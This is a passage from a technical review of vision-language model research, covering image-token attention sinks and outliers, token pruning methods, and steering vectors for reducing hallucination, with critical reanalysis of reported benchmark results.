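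*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) traces how the language model's sinks form. Before the first layer, these image tokens don't resemble the start token. The feed-forward network in the second layer turns them to point in almost the same direction as the start token, and they mostly keep this direction in later layers. But which tokens become sinks is partly settled before the language model, because the vectors that become sinks are already nearly the same in every picture when they enter it, with cosine similarities above 0.95.

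Zhang and colleagues' comparison of models also suggests that the language model affects how much attention image sinks receive. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an image encoder but have language models from different generations of Qwen. Image sinks received 2% of the image attention in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B.

The two LLaVA studies differ on whether the language model attends to the encoder's outliers. Luo and colleagues found that each outlier received 1.13% of the attention on average, compared with 1.27% for each of the language model's sinks and 0.15% for each ordinary image token. Fan and colleagues report that the language model gives the outliers little attention. They counted vectors longer than 75 in the encoder's last layer as outliers, while Luo and colleagues used a cut-off of 100, so the two groups may not have measured the same tokens.

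### Do the encoder's outliers carry useful information?

Luo and colleagues argue that the outliers summarise the whole picture and that VLMs should make better use of them. They passed each image token through the language model without letting it exchange information with the other image tokens, then read the final hidden state as words. In 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people, the outliers often produced "cat" or "person", much more often than ordinary tokens did.

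Luo and colleagues also gave LLaVA only the outliers, or everything except the outliers, on 600 questions from five benchmarks. GPT-4o had rated how complex each picture was and how much the question concerned the picture as a whole. The outliers alone did well on simple pictures with general questions, while removing them helped with questions about details in complex pictures. They didn't report a test with a blank image, which would show how many of the general questions the model could answer without seeing a picture.

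Fan and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They averaged the outliers in each of 1,000 pictures and found that the averages from different pictures had cosine similarities above 0.99. A vector that is the same for every picture can't carry information about a particular one. They also removed the outliers before the language model's first layer, with no loss in performance. The table gives average scores for four groups of benchmarks.

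| Image tokens removed from LLaVA-1.5-7B | General questions | Reading text | Finding a described object | Hallucination tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 |
| Language-model sinks | 58.6 | 37.0 | 54.4 | 61.3 |
| Encoder outliers | 58.7 | 37.2 | 53.8 | 61.1 |
| Both | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 |

The high similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the outliers are so long. Suppose each outlier is the sum of a part shared by all pictures and a perpendicular part that is unrelated between pictures. A cosine of 0.99 then means that the second part accounts for 1% of the squared length, so it is 10% as long as the whole vector. In a vector of length 100, the part that can differ between pictures has length 10. Luo and colleagues' word test suggests that this part matters, since identical vectors could not produce "cat" for one set of pictures and "person"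 for another.

The removal results are compatible with both views. If the ordinary tokens also show that the picture contains a cat, the model can still recognize the cat without the outliers. Removing tokens tests whether a model needs them, not whether they are enough on their own, which requires using them alone. The outliers probably contain some information about the whole picture, but LLaVA can get it elsewhere.

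Attempts to exploit the outliers have mostly produced small gains, which fits this reading. Luo and colleagues moved them to the front of the image tokens in four existing VLMs, so that all the other image tokens could attend to them. Average scores on four general benchmarks rose by 0.02 to 0.42 points, and scores on MathVista, a set of math problems with pictures, rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Accuracy on TextVQA, which tests reading text in photographs, fell in three of the four models.

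They also trained new models with a separate projector for the outliers and a step that chooses which tokens to use for each question. With LLaVA-7B, the average over the four general benchmarks improved by only 0.04 or 0.21 points, depending on how the model chose the tokens. A 3-billion-parameter model gained up to 5.8 points, but its baseline was oddly weak, scoring 51.1% on GQA while a related model a sixth of the size scored 58.0%.

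### Which image tokens matter, and in which layers

LLaVA-1.5-7B can do without many more image tokens than just the sinks. Fan and colleagues found another large group, which they call dead tokens, that are similar in every picture and far from the vectors of any words, but receive little attention. Removing these tokens, about 30% of all image tokens, raised the score for finding a described object from 54.0 to 57.7 and left scores on the other three groups of benchmarks almost unchanged. Removing the same number of other image tokens at random lowered the object-finding score to 48.5.

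That leaves about 60% of the image tokens, which Fan and colleagues call alive. This is close to the 55% to 62% that Krojer and colleagues found interpretable in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, although nobody has checked whether the two methods pick out the same tokens. Even among the alive tokens, few directly match an object's name. When Fan and colleagues compared tokens inside objects' bounding boxes with the language model's input vocabulary, about 2% matched the object's name at the start and about 10% did after the seventh layer.

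They then tested whether the language model needs to process image tokens at all before text tokens attend to them. They retrained LLaVA with parts of this processing switched off, while text tokens could still attend to the image tokens. In other versions, the image tokens skipped the language model's early layers.

| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | General questions | Reading text | Finding a described object | Hallucination tests |
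|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 |
| No attention between image tokens | 58.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 | 62.0 |
| No feed-forward updates to image tokens | 57.8 | 35.4 | 50.6 | 61.7 |
| Image tokens enter at layer 5 | 58.4 | 36.7 | 56.8 | 61.1 |
| Image tokens enter at layer 8 | 57.9 | 35.9 | 52.7 | 61.1 |
| Image tokens enter at layer 10 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 60.1 |

Removing attention between image tokens hardly affected the model's answers to general questions, but made it much worse at finding the object a phrase describes. That task requires comparing places in the picture, and the image encoder's own attention evidently doesn't make all of these comparisons in advance.

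Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens resemble text from the middle layers as soon as they enter the language model. If that resemblance is real, image tokens should be able to skip the early layers, and after retraining they could. Entering at layer 5 even improved the scores for finding objects, and the losses were still modest at layer 10 of 32. But retraining lets the model adapt to the missing steps, so the late-entry experiments show which steps a VLM can do without, but they don't show what the original LLaVA does in its early layers.

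### Using norms and sinks to prune image tokens

The main practical use of this research is pruning, or discarding most image tokens to save time and memory. Many pruning methods keep the tokens that receive the most attention. VisionZip, for example, ranks patches by the attention they get from the image encoder's summary token. The long outlier vectors rank highest, so some of the tokens such a method keeps are near-copies of the same background patch.

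SinkPruner first replaces the outliers, the longest 1% of patch vectors (six of LLaVA-1.5's 576), with their average. From the rest, it keeps the patches that receive the most attention from the summary token, then adds the patches that differ most from those already chosen. A second stage, in an early layer of the language model, keeps the tokens that receive the most attention from the question.

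OccamToken doesn't fix the number of tokens in advance. It adds a register to the encoder by Jiang, Dravid and colleagues' method and uses the register's attention as a threshold. It keeps an image token v if its attention score s satisfies

$$s(v) \ge \lambda\, s(r)$$

where r is the register and λ sets how strict the test is. The first stage measures attention from the encoder's summary token and the second measures attention from the question, so the number of tokens varies with both the picture and the question. In one kitchen photograph, the first stage kept 256 tokens. A question about the colour of a knife then reduced them to 9, and one about whether a refrigerator stood to the left of the stove reduced them to 17.

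The register also makes the attention scores more useful for ranking. The OccamToken paper measures this with the effective number of attended tokens, which is the exponential of the attention's entropy and equals n when n tokens share the attention equally. In the paper's example, adding the register raised this number from 42 to 281.

The next table shows how much of LLaVA-1.5-7B's full performance each method preserved. The two papers average over different benchmarks, so the table also gives an average over the six they share, leaving out MME.

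| Method | 64 tokens, as reported | 64 tokens, six shared benchmarks | 32 tokens, as reported | 32 tokens, six shared benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionZip | 93.2% | 93.6% | 85.2% | 88.3% |
| SinkPruner | 96.5% | 96.9% | 91.2% | 94.2% |
| OccamToken | 98.1% | 98.2% | 97.2% | 97.6% |

MME distorts the comparison at 32 tokens. The SinkPruner paper reports an MME score of 1247 for VisionZip, while the OccamToken paper reports 1536 for the same method and budget. The two papers agree on the other six benchmarks they share. The lower score may cover only part of MME, in which case SinkPruner's reported 91.2% would also be too low.

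Handling the outliers accounts for only part of SinkPruner's advantage. Leaving the outliers in lowered its MMBench score from 61.6 to 59.9, while leaving out the stage that uses the question instead lowered it to 59.4. Adding the outlier filter to VisionZip preserved another 0.9 to 2.6 percentage points of the original performance on MMBench and POPE. These gains come from better use of a small token budget, so they are consistent with Fan and colleagues' finding that removing outliers changes nothing when all the other tokens remain.

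Deleting the outliers gave a slightly lower MMBench score than keeping their average (60.2 compared with 61.6). This weakly supports Luo and colleagues' view that the outliers contain information about the whole picture, which would be more valuable when few other tokens are left. OccamToken also always keeps its register, but its developers don't report what happens without it, so we can't tell from their results how much the register contributes.

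Pruning image tokens saves time mostly before the model starts generating text. With OccamToken pruning the image to 32 tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B processed the input in 26 milliseconds, down from 59, and used 47 megabytes to store keys and values, down from 313. The time to generate each new word hardly changed.

Both methods also work on other models, with larger losses in some cases. With about 11% of the image tokens, SinkPruner preserved 91.8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's performance and OccamToken preserved 92.0% of Qwen3-VL-8B's. On LLaVA-NeXT, which starts with 2,880 image tokens, OccamToken preserved 93.8% of performance with an average of 40 tokens.

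These averages depend heavily on what the benchmarks test. With 40 tokens, LLaVA-NeXT's score on POPE, which only tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, fell from 86.8 to 85.7. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, it fell from 61.3 to 51.8. The two Qwen models also lost 10 to 12 points on TextVQA when they kept 11% of their tokens. A model can recognize a dog from a few patches, but the letters on a sign may each be in a different patch, and the model can't read letters in patches that were discarded.

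## Steering hidden states to reduce hallucination

Steering changes a VLM's hidden states directly, while redistributing attention changes how much the model takes from each image token. ProjectAway and steering with SAE features both target one object or concept at a time. Other researchers have looked for a single direction that makes descriptions of any image more accurate. They have tested their vectors mainly with CHAIR and POPE, and mostly on LLaVA-1.5.

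### Subtracting one average from another

To build a basic steering vector, researchers run a model on the same examples under two conditions and save its hidden states. They might compare runs with and without the image, or correct captions with captions that mention invented objects. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Where It Matters*, write the comparison with and without the image as

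$$v^{(l)} = \underset{x}{\mathrm{average}}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(h^{\text{image}}_{l,t}(x) - h^{\text{no image}}_{l,t}(x)\Big)\right]$$

where x is an example, T is the number of tokens in the answer and l is the layer. While the model writes, researchers add a multiple of v to the hidden state at each chosen layer:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

If the average hidden state is (2, 5) with the image and (1, 3) without it, v is (1, 2). At a strength λ of 0.5, a hidden state of (4, 0) becomes (4.5, 1).

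The subtraction keeps every difference between the two conditions. For example, a model might also give shorter answers without an image, and v would then contain that difference in length along with any information about accuracy.

### How far a vector moves a hidden state

The effect of a given λ depends on how long λv is compared with the hidden state. As with the model's own updates, the same addition turns a long hidden state less than a short one, so it usually has less effect in later layers, where norms are larger. A more informative measure of strength is

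$$r = \frac{\lambda\,\|v\|}{\|h\|}$$

The hidden state is a running sum, so vectors added at several layers also accumulate. Published values of λ therefore cannot be compared between methods that use vectors of different lengths or steer different numbers of layers.

Researchers can keep the norm fixed by rescaling the hidden state after the addition:

$$h'' = \|h\|\,\frac{h+\lambda v}{\|h+\lambda v\|}$$

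For h = (6, 8) and λv = (4, −3), the sum is (10, 5), with length 11.2. Rescaling it to the original length of 10 gives about (8.9, 4.5), which has the same direction. The next block computes nearly the same update with or without rescaling, but rescaling prevents additions like this one from lengthening the hidden state, which would make later updates change its direction less.

Rescaling doesn't make a large λ safe. If λv is at a right angle to h and five times as long, the rescaled vector's component along h is only about a fifth of h's original length, and most of what the hidden state encoded is lost. None of the five 2026 methods described below includes the rescaling step in its update formula.

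### VTI and shorter captions

The usual baseline for these methods is Visual and Textual Intervention (VTI), which Liu, Ye and Zou introduced in 2024. VTI steers both the image encoder and the language model by adding vectors at every layer with a fixed strength. The vectors come from comparing images with randomly masked copies, and correct captions with hallucinated ones. The VTI results below come from tests run by developers of rival methods.

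Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, tested VTI on LLaVA-1.5 with 1,000 MSCOCO images. CHAIR_s fell from 48.8% to 40.7%, but average caption length also fell, from 98.7 to 80.3. Recall, the share of objects in a picture that the caption names, fell from 77.7% to 75.1%. Hallucination and caption length both declined as they increased the steering strength.

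They traced the shortening to the token that ends a caption. For a fixed caption, they compared this token's score z with the highest score of any other token at each step t:

$$\text{margin}_t = \max_{y \neq \text{end}} z_t(y) - z_t(\text{end})$$

VTI lowered the margin throughout the caption, so the model was more likely to stop early.

A rough calculation shows how much shortening could matter. If hallucinations occur independently and at a constant rate along a caption, cutting the captions to 81% of their length would change CHAIR_s from 48.8% to

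$$1-(1-0.488)^{80.3/98.7} \approx 42.0\%$$

On this estimate, shorter captions account for nearly 7 points of VTI's 8-point improvement. For Qwen-VL, an older Qwen model, the same calculation gives a fall from 38.7% to about 34% from shortening alone, while VTI reached 31.4%. Shortening would explain even more of the improvement if hallucinations are more common near the end of a caption.

A caption can also name fewer objects without getting shorter, and recall helps to detect this. In the comparison by Zhang, Li and colleagues, a steering method called SHARP lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_s from 46.0% to 34.8%, but it also lowered recall from 78.9% to 59.7%, because its captions left out many real objects as well as invented ones.

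### REVIS and the language prior

In *REVIS*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) attribute the side effects of steering to the language prior, the model's tendency to guess plausible content from language alone. They argue that a vector built from runs with and without an image contains part of this prior, so adding the vector also encourages guessing.

To remove it, they gave the model ready-made text and saved the hidden state of the last token. A raw visual vector, v_raw, is the average for correct captions with the image minus the average for the same captions without it. A second vector, v_prior, represents guessing. It is the average for hallucinated captions without an image minus the average for refusals such as "I don't see any image here." REVIS removes from the first vector the part that lies along the second:

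$$v_\perp = v_{\text{raw}} - \frac{v_{\text{raw}} \cdot v_{\text{prior}}}{\|v_{\text{prior}}\|^2}\,v_{\text{prior}}$$

Suppose v_raw = (5, 1) and v_prior = (1, 1). Their dot product is 6 and the squared length of v_prior is 2, so REVIS subtracts 3 × (1, 1) from v_raw and gets v_⊥ = (2, −2). The dot product of v_⊥ and v_prior is zero, so adding v_⊥ to a hidden state does not move it along v_prior.

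The projection also shortens the vector, in this case from 5.1 to 2.8, which complicates the main evidence that projecting helps. With the raw vector, results got worse above a strength of 0.5. Near 0.7 the model wrote nothing or repeated itself, and CHAIR fell to zero because there were no invented objects to count. The projected vector stayed stable at higher strengths, and Wu and colleagues used 1.6 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But they also report a high cosine similarity between v_raw and v_prior in deep layers. If it were 0.9, the projected vector would be only 44% as long as the raw one, so at a strength of 1.6 it would be about as long as the raw vector at 0.7. Comparing the two vectors at equal lengths would show whether removing the prior helps.

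The projected vector can also make a model's output unusable. With the vector applied at a strength of 1.5, LLaVA-1.5 answered a request to describe a girl on a tennis court with only "image.jpg)". Wu and colleagues speculate that the vector may encode the general idea of an image.

REVIS adds its vector at one layer, and only when the hidden state's cosine similarity to the vector falls below a threshold. Removing the threshold didn't change Qwen2.5-VL's CHAIR_s, but it made LLaVA-1.5 repeat the word "until" over and over. The choice of layer mattered even more in LLaVA-1.5. Steering at layer 30 gave a CHAIR_s of 30%, while steering one layer later gave 51%, close to the unsteered 54%.

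The table shows REVIS's results with a limit of 512 tokens per caption. MM-Vet is a set of open-ended questions that test general abilities such as recognition, reading and maths.

| Model | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54% → 30% | 15.8% → 14.2% | 35.9 → 33.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 30% → 26% | 7.5% → 6.3% | 47.0 → 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31% → 25% | 8.1% → 8.2% | 70.2 → 72.2 |
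| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52% → 46% | 11.1% → 9.0% | 74.3 → 74.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45% → 43% | 9.1% → 7.9% | |
| InternVL3-8B | 29% → 24% | 8.4% → 7.9% | |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 30% → 23% | 9.1% → 5.7% | |

CHAIR_s fell in all seven models, but the test used only 100 images, so the 6-point improvement for Qwen2.5-VL-7B amounts to six captions. That result also came from the best of the six steering strengths that Wu and colleagues tried. The other five gave a CHAIR_s between 26% and 30%, with no clear trend.

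The two CHAIR scores also changed by different amounts. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell in both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5, but the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated didn't fall at all in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and fell only slightly in LLaVA-1.5. This could happen if the steered captions named fewer objects with the same error rate. If errors were independent, LLaVA-1.5's scores would imply a drop from about 4.5 object mentions per caption to 2.3. The errors could instead have become concentrated in fewer captions. Wu and colleagues don't report caption length or recall for this test, but in their one full example from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the steered description has about 155 words and the original about 210. The evidence from InternVL3.5 is stronger because both scores fell substantially.

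REVIS raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average POPE accuracy from 88.2% to 90.0% with a steering vector that made the model answer yes more often. The share of present objects that the model confirmed rose from 79.8% to 86.4%. Half of POPE's questions concern absent objects, so these figures imply that the share of absent objects it wrongly confirmed also rose, from 3.4% to 6.4%. Accuracy still improved because the model had answered no too often before steering.

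Wu and colleagues found that the effect of VTI can depend heavily on the token limit. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VTI lowered CHAIR_s from 14% to 9% with a limit of 64 tokens, but raised it from 31% to 35% with a limit of 512. It also reduced the model's MM-Vet score from 70.2 to 56.4.

### Optimising a vector on one picture

In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, Shi, Yang and Liu (2026) also find a steering vector, but by gradient descent on a single training picture. To choose the picture, their method, OSGA, has the model write several captions for each picture in a pool and selects the picture whose captions vary most in how much hallucination they contain. The chosen picture shows giraffes on a hillside, which one caption describes correctly and another describes with an ostrich added.

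Training starts from a random vector v and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It adjusts v to raise the probability of the good caption y⁺ and lower that of the bad caption y⁻:

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\sum_k \log P(y^+_k \mid v) - \sum_k \log\big(1-P(y^-_k \mid v)\big) + \gamma\,D(v,E)$$

The probability of each token also depends on the image, the prompt and the earlier tokens. The last term, with weight γ, penalises the distance D between v and an anchor E. To compute E, OSGA uses an image generator to draw a picture from the model's own caption, then subtracts a multiple of that picture's image tokens from a multiple of the original image's tokens. Hallucinated objects in the caption appear in the generated picture but not in the original, so the difference should point away from them.

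OSGA adds the finished vector to every image token at one layer. On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_s fell from 53.0% to 28.8% and CHAIR_i from 14.0% to 7.7%, while recall fell from 81.0% to 77.3%. Shi and colleagues report that an F1 score combining accuracy and recall rose from 73.0 to 79.5. These figures match an F1 calculated from recall and the average of the two CHAIR scores. With CHAIR_i alone, the share of mentioned objects that are invented, F1 rises only from 83.4 to 84.1 because lower recall offsets most of the gain from inventing fewer objects.

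Shi and colleagues also optimised vectors on ten randomly chosen examples. These vectors lowered CHAIR_s to 24.6% on average, slightly below the 25.8% for their selected example in the same comparison. But average recall was 67.4% with the random examples and 77.6% with the selected one. Careful selection therefore seems to preserve mentions of real objects rather than remove more hallucinations. The selection also requires labels for the objects in each picture, which are needed to calculate CHAIR, although it is described as self-supervised.

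The OSGA paper argues that the method doesn't reduce hallucination by shortening captions, because it also improves FaithScore and HalFscore, two tests that check the claims in a description. Captions with fewer claims could also do better on these tests, though, and recall on HalFscore did fall slightly. Caption lengths would be more direct evidence, but the main results don't include them.

At strengths above 1, OSGA worked best in layers 1 to 5 of LLaVA-1.5 and increased hallucination in layers 10 to 22. REVIS worked best near the last layer. This difference may arise because the two methods change different tokens. OSGA changes image tokens, and text tokens can use the changed content only in later layers. REVIS changes the hidden state of the token the model is writing, so changes made near the last layer still affect the next word.

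### Learning a perturbation instead of adding noise

Some methods derive steering vectors by comparing a picture with a noisy or masked copy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that random damage to the picture also affects when the model stops writing and which words it prefers. Their method, MESA, learns a small change to the image tokens that should cause hallucination but have little other effect.

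They built it in three steps:

1. They damaged pictures by adding noise, masking patches, blurring or shuffling pieces, and also ran the model without a picture. They saved the model's scores for the first word of its answer in each case, along with its scores for the original picture.
2. They trained a two-layer network to add a change δ to the image tokens. One loss term pulls the model's predictions towards those for the damaged pictures, using the 50 most likely tokens. Another keeps the predictions close to the original ones but ignores the top few tokens, where they expect hallucinations to appear.
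3. They subtracted the hidden states with δ from those without it and used the main direction of these differences as the steering vector for each layer.

MESA adds the vectors to the generated tokens at all layers. On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_s fell from 48.8% to 31.0%, average caption length from 98.7 to 93.5, and recall from 77.7% to 75.8%. By the same calculation as for VTI, captions of this length would have a CHAIR_s of about 47%, so shortening explains only a small part of the improvement. On Qwen-VL, CHAIR_s fell from 38.7% to 29.0%, captions became slightly longer, and recall didn't change. This result is the strongest evidence among these studies that steering can reduce hallucination without making captions shorter or less complete.

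The reason MESA works is less certain. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained δ with only the term that causes hallucination, steering lowered CHAIR_s on LLaVA-1.5 to 46.4%. Training with only the term that preserves the original predictions lowered it further, to 41.6%, even though that term doesn't train δ to capture hallucination. Combining the two terms worked much better than using either alone, but the result with only the preservation term suggests that some of the benefit could come from almost any disturbance of the right size.

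### Raising attention to the image by the smallest amount

Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, calculate the steering vector from the model's own attention, without training examples. They first measured the average attention score for the image tokens, before softmax turns scores into weights, for each of about 3,000 object words in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for 500 MSCOCO images. Among the one-ninth of words with the lowest scores, about 28% named hallucinated objects, compared with about 9% to 12% in the groups with higher scores.

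Their method, BRACS, raises this score whenever it drops below a threshold τ. They write the score as g · x, where x is the hidden state and g depends on the model's weights and the image. The shortest vector that brings the score up to τ is

$$\theta = \frac{\max(\tau - g \cdot x,\ 0)}{\|g\|^2}\,g$$

Suppose g = (3, 4), the score is −8, and the threshold is −5, the value used for LLaVA-1.5. Then θ = (0.36, 0.48), which has length 0.6, and adding it raises the score by exactly 3, to the threshold. A score of −6 requires a vector of length 0.2, and a score above −5 requires none.

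The formula is exact only if the score is a fixed linear function of x. In a Pre-Norm model, attention reads a rescaled copy of the hidden state, so the same θ raises the score less when the hidden state has a larger norm. If BRACS adds θ to the running sum, as Jana and colleagues describe, the score won't exactly equal the threshold.

On 500 MSCOCO images, BRACS lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR_s from 47.8% to 40.0% when the model always chose the most likely next token. CHAIR_i fell from 13.0% to 10.9%, and recall fell from 78.9% to 77.3%. With random sampling, CHAIR_s fell from 56.6% to 47.2% while recall rose by 1.7 points.

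Jana and colleagues also compared changing the whole hidden state with changing only the current token's attention query. On 500 images with the same settings, changing the hidden state lowered CHAIR_s by 7.8 points, compared with 1.8 for changing the query. Their explanation is that adding θ to the hidden state also changes the keys and values, which the model saves and reuses for later tokens.

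But a change to the hidden state also stays in the running sum, so it reaches the feed-forward networks and the output without passing through attention. Most of the improvement could come this way. Low attention to the image would then be a useful sign of hallucination but not its main cause. Measuring image attention after both kinds of edit would help separate the explanations.

Jana and colleagues chose the settings for LLaVA-1.5 using POPE's adversarial questions, where accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. Average accuracy over all three POPE question sets rose from 85.1% to 86.6%. The accuracy and F1 scores together imply that wrong "yes" answers about absent objects rose from roughly 6% to 11%, similar to the change with REVIS. Scores on three general benchmarks rose slightly, including MMBench (from 72.7 to 72.8), but LLaVA-Bench, which tests open-ended answers, fell from 58.2 to 54.8.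 BRACS generated text at 80% of the normal speed.

### Setting the strength token by token

Many words in a caption hardly depend on the picture. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured this by comparing each token's log probability with and without the image, keeping the preceding words the same. The difference was close to zero for most tokens and large for a few.

The basic recipe averages over all tokens, so if one token in 20 carries a consistent shift caused by the image, the average contains only a twentieth of that shift. Increasing λ can restore its size, but also amplifies random variation from the other 19 tokens. TLVS instead compares the hidden states of the tokens that depend most on the image with those of the tokens that depend least. It first scales each hidden state to length 1 so that long ones don't dominate the average. The tokens that depend most on the image are probably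 more often names of objects and colours, so the resulting direction may partly separate kinds of words.

They then trained the vector on answers in which people had corrected hallucinations. When the model writes, TLVS sets a new strength for each token, using the difference S_t between the model's predictions with and without the image:

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{\min} + (\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min})\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{S_t-b}{s}\right)$$

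Here b and s set where and how quickly the strength rises. TLVS then smooths the strength over successive tokens and caps it. It has to run the model twice for every token, which increased the time per token from 31 to 64 milliseconds.

The table shows how each step affected LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER, another hallucination benchmark. Coverage is the share of the picture's labelled objects that the model mentions.

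| Version | Responses with a hallucination | Mentions that are hallucinated | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 36.4% | 12.0% | 50.3% |
| Initial vector, fixed strength | 35.9% | 7.4% | 45.4% |
| Trained vector, fixed strength | 28.1% | 4.1% | 44.5% |
| Trained vector, adaptive strength | 19.7% | 3.8% | 51.8% |

Steering with a fixed strength made the model mention fewer real objects. Adaptive strength reversed this loss and further reduced the number of responses with a hallucination. Zhang, Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They didn't test the initial vector with adaptive strength, so their results don't show how well adaptive strength would work without training on human corrections.

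TLVS and BRACS use nearly opposite rules for when to steer. TLVS steers hardest when the image strongly affects the next word, while BRACS steers when the model pays little attention to the image. Both reduced hallucination, so these results don't show which kind of token most needs correcting. The rules may also differ less in practice than in theory, since BRACS left the hidden state unchanged in only about 16% of the steered layers on POPE's adversarial questions.

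### Comparing the results

The next table collects the CHAIR results. A blank cell means that the study's main results don't include that figure. The VTI rows come from the MESA study.

| Method and model | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | Recall | Average caption length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTI, LLaVA-1.5 | 48.8% → 40.7% | 13.4% → 12.0% | 77.7% → 75.1% | 98.7 → 80.3 |
| VTI, Qwen-VL | 38.7% → 31.4% | 14.3% → 9.3% | 72.7% → 72.3% | 82.4 → 70.1 |
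| OSGA, LLaVA-1.5 | 53.0% → 28.8% | 14.0% → 7.7% | 81.0% → 77.3% | |
| REVIS, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.0% → 30.0% | 15.8% → 14.2% | | |
| MESA, LLaVA-1.5 | 48.8% → 31.0% | 13.4% → 8.6% | 77.7% → 75.8% | 98.7 → 93.5 |
| MESA, Qwen-VL | 38.7% → 29.0% | 14.3% → 8.2% | 72.7% → 72.7% | 82.4 → 83.7 |
| BRACS, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.8% → 40.0% | 13.0% → 10.9% | 78.9% → 77.3% | |
| BRACS, Qwen-VL-Chat | 46.6% → 40.8% | 12.5% → 11.2% | 75.6% → 77.4% | |
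| TLVS, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.0% → 31.2% | 12.8% → 9.7% | 78.9% → 82.2% | |
| TLVS, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.0% → 12.0% | 7.0% → 5.2% | 86.7% → 83.9% | |

These results don't support a ranking of the methods. Unsteered LLaVA-1.5 scored from 46% to 54% on CHAIR_s, depending on the study's images and settings. That range is as large as the improvement from BRACS. BRACS's test also limited captions to 140 tokens, while MESA's and REVIS's allowed 512.

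With TLVS, LLaVA-1.5-7B named more real objects and fewer invented ones, and BRACS had the same effect on Qwen-VL-Chat. This higher recall makes it unlikely that the improvement comes entirely from leaving out objects. Caption length still matters, though, because a model may name the main objects early and add the invented ones in its last sentences. A shorter caption could then remove hallucinations with little loss of recall. A direct test would be to cut the unsteered model's captions to the length of the steered ones and score both sets.

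None of the main comparisons includes a random vector of the same length added at the same layers. ProjectAway's results suggested that hallucinated objects may be easy to remove. If so, many changes to the hidden states might lower CHAIR, and a method's success wouldn't show that its vector represents accuracy. OSGA's vectors from random examples can't replace this control, because Shi and colleagues optimised each one to favour a good caption over a bad one. The closest available test is a version of MESA trained only to preserve the original predictions, which produced about 40% of the full method's reduction in CHAIR_s.

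## Where steering works and what else it changes

Researchers can use steering to reduce hallucination and also to find where in a model a concept affects the output. They add a vector for the concept at one layer at a time and record the layers at which this makes the model start to mention the concept. Unlike a trained probe, this method tests the concept's effect on what the model writes. It doesn't show what else the vector changes. Other researchers have measured those changes, mostly in text-only tests.

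### Mapping visual concepts with steering

*Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Deng, Ju and colleagues, 2026) steered six VLMs towards four kinds of concept: entities (physical objects), visual styles, emotions and abstract concepts such as justice. Each steering vector came from 100 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without. For entities, the second image was a copy of the first with the object edited out. For abstract concepts, it showed the opposite, such as war when the concept was peace.

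The vector is the average difference between the last prompt token's hidden states for the two images. Deng and colleagues added it at a strength of 1 while the model described a new picture. With a "fish" vector, a model said that a glass on a table of fruit contained what looked like a fish. GPT-4o judged whether each description expressed the concept. The table gives the success rate at the best layer for four of the models.

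| Concept | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 63.7% | 61.0% | 64.7% | 39.5% |
| Visual style | 21.5% | 29.1% | 56.2% | 11.8% |
| Emotion | 79.0% | 55.6% | 67.3% | 73.0% |
| Abstract concept | 24.4% | 17.4% | 16.0% | 27.6% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that these models represent emotions most distinctly and abstract concepts least, but the prompts also differed between concept types. For emotions, the model was asked about the picture's emotional atmosphere, which invites an emotion word. For entities, it was asked for a concise description, which leaves little room to mention something that isn't in the picture, such as a fish. The judge could also count steering as successful when the unsteered description already expressed the concept and the steered one kept it.

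Deng and colleagues measured how many layers a vector works in using 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If a vector works equally well in k of n layers and fails in the rest, this index is k/n. For success rates, the index averaged 0.07 for entities and 0.43 for abstract concepts. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, the entity value of 0.051 is equivalent to between one and two layers, and the abstract value of 0.415 to about twelve. They conclude that entities are localised and abstract concepts are distributed.

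However, the published index may be reversed. In a 28-layer model, the usual formula can't give a value below 1/28, or 0.036, yet the paper reports values as low as 0.009 for the similarity between description and concept in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This similarity should vary little between layers, so its index should be close to 1. The increase in the target word's score grows exponentially with depth, so its index should be low, but most of the published values are above 0.9. Both results make sense if the paper printed the Gini coefficient itself. If the success rates have the same error, entities are the most evenly spread of the four kinds and the conclusion is backwards.

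### Two peaks for entities

Deng and colleagues also counted how often each layer was the best one for steering, judged by similarity. Their detailed analysis covers Gemma 3, a family of Google models. The best layers for styles were spread throughout the network, while those for emotions were in the middle and those for abstract concepts were near the end. The counts for entities peaked at layers 19 and 33. The patterns were similar in the two sizes of Gemma 3 but varied considerably between model families, so these positions may not apply to Qwen or LLaVA.

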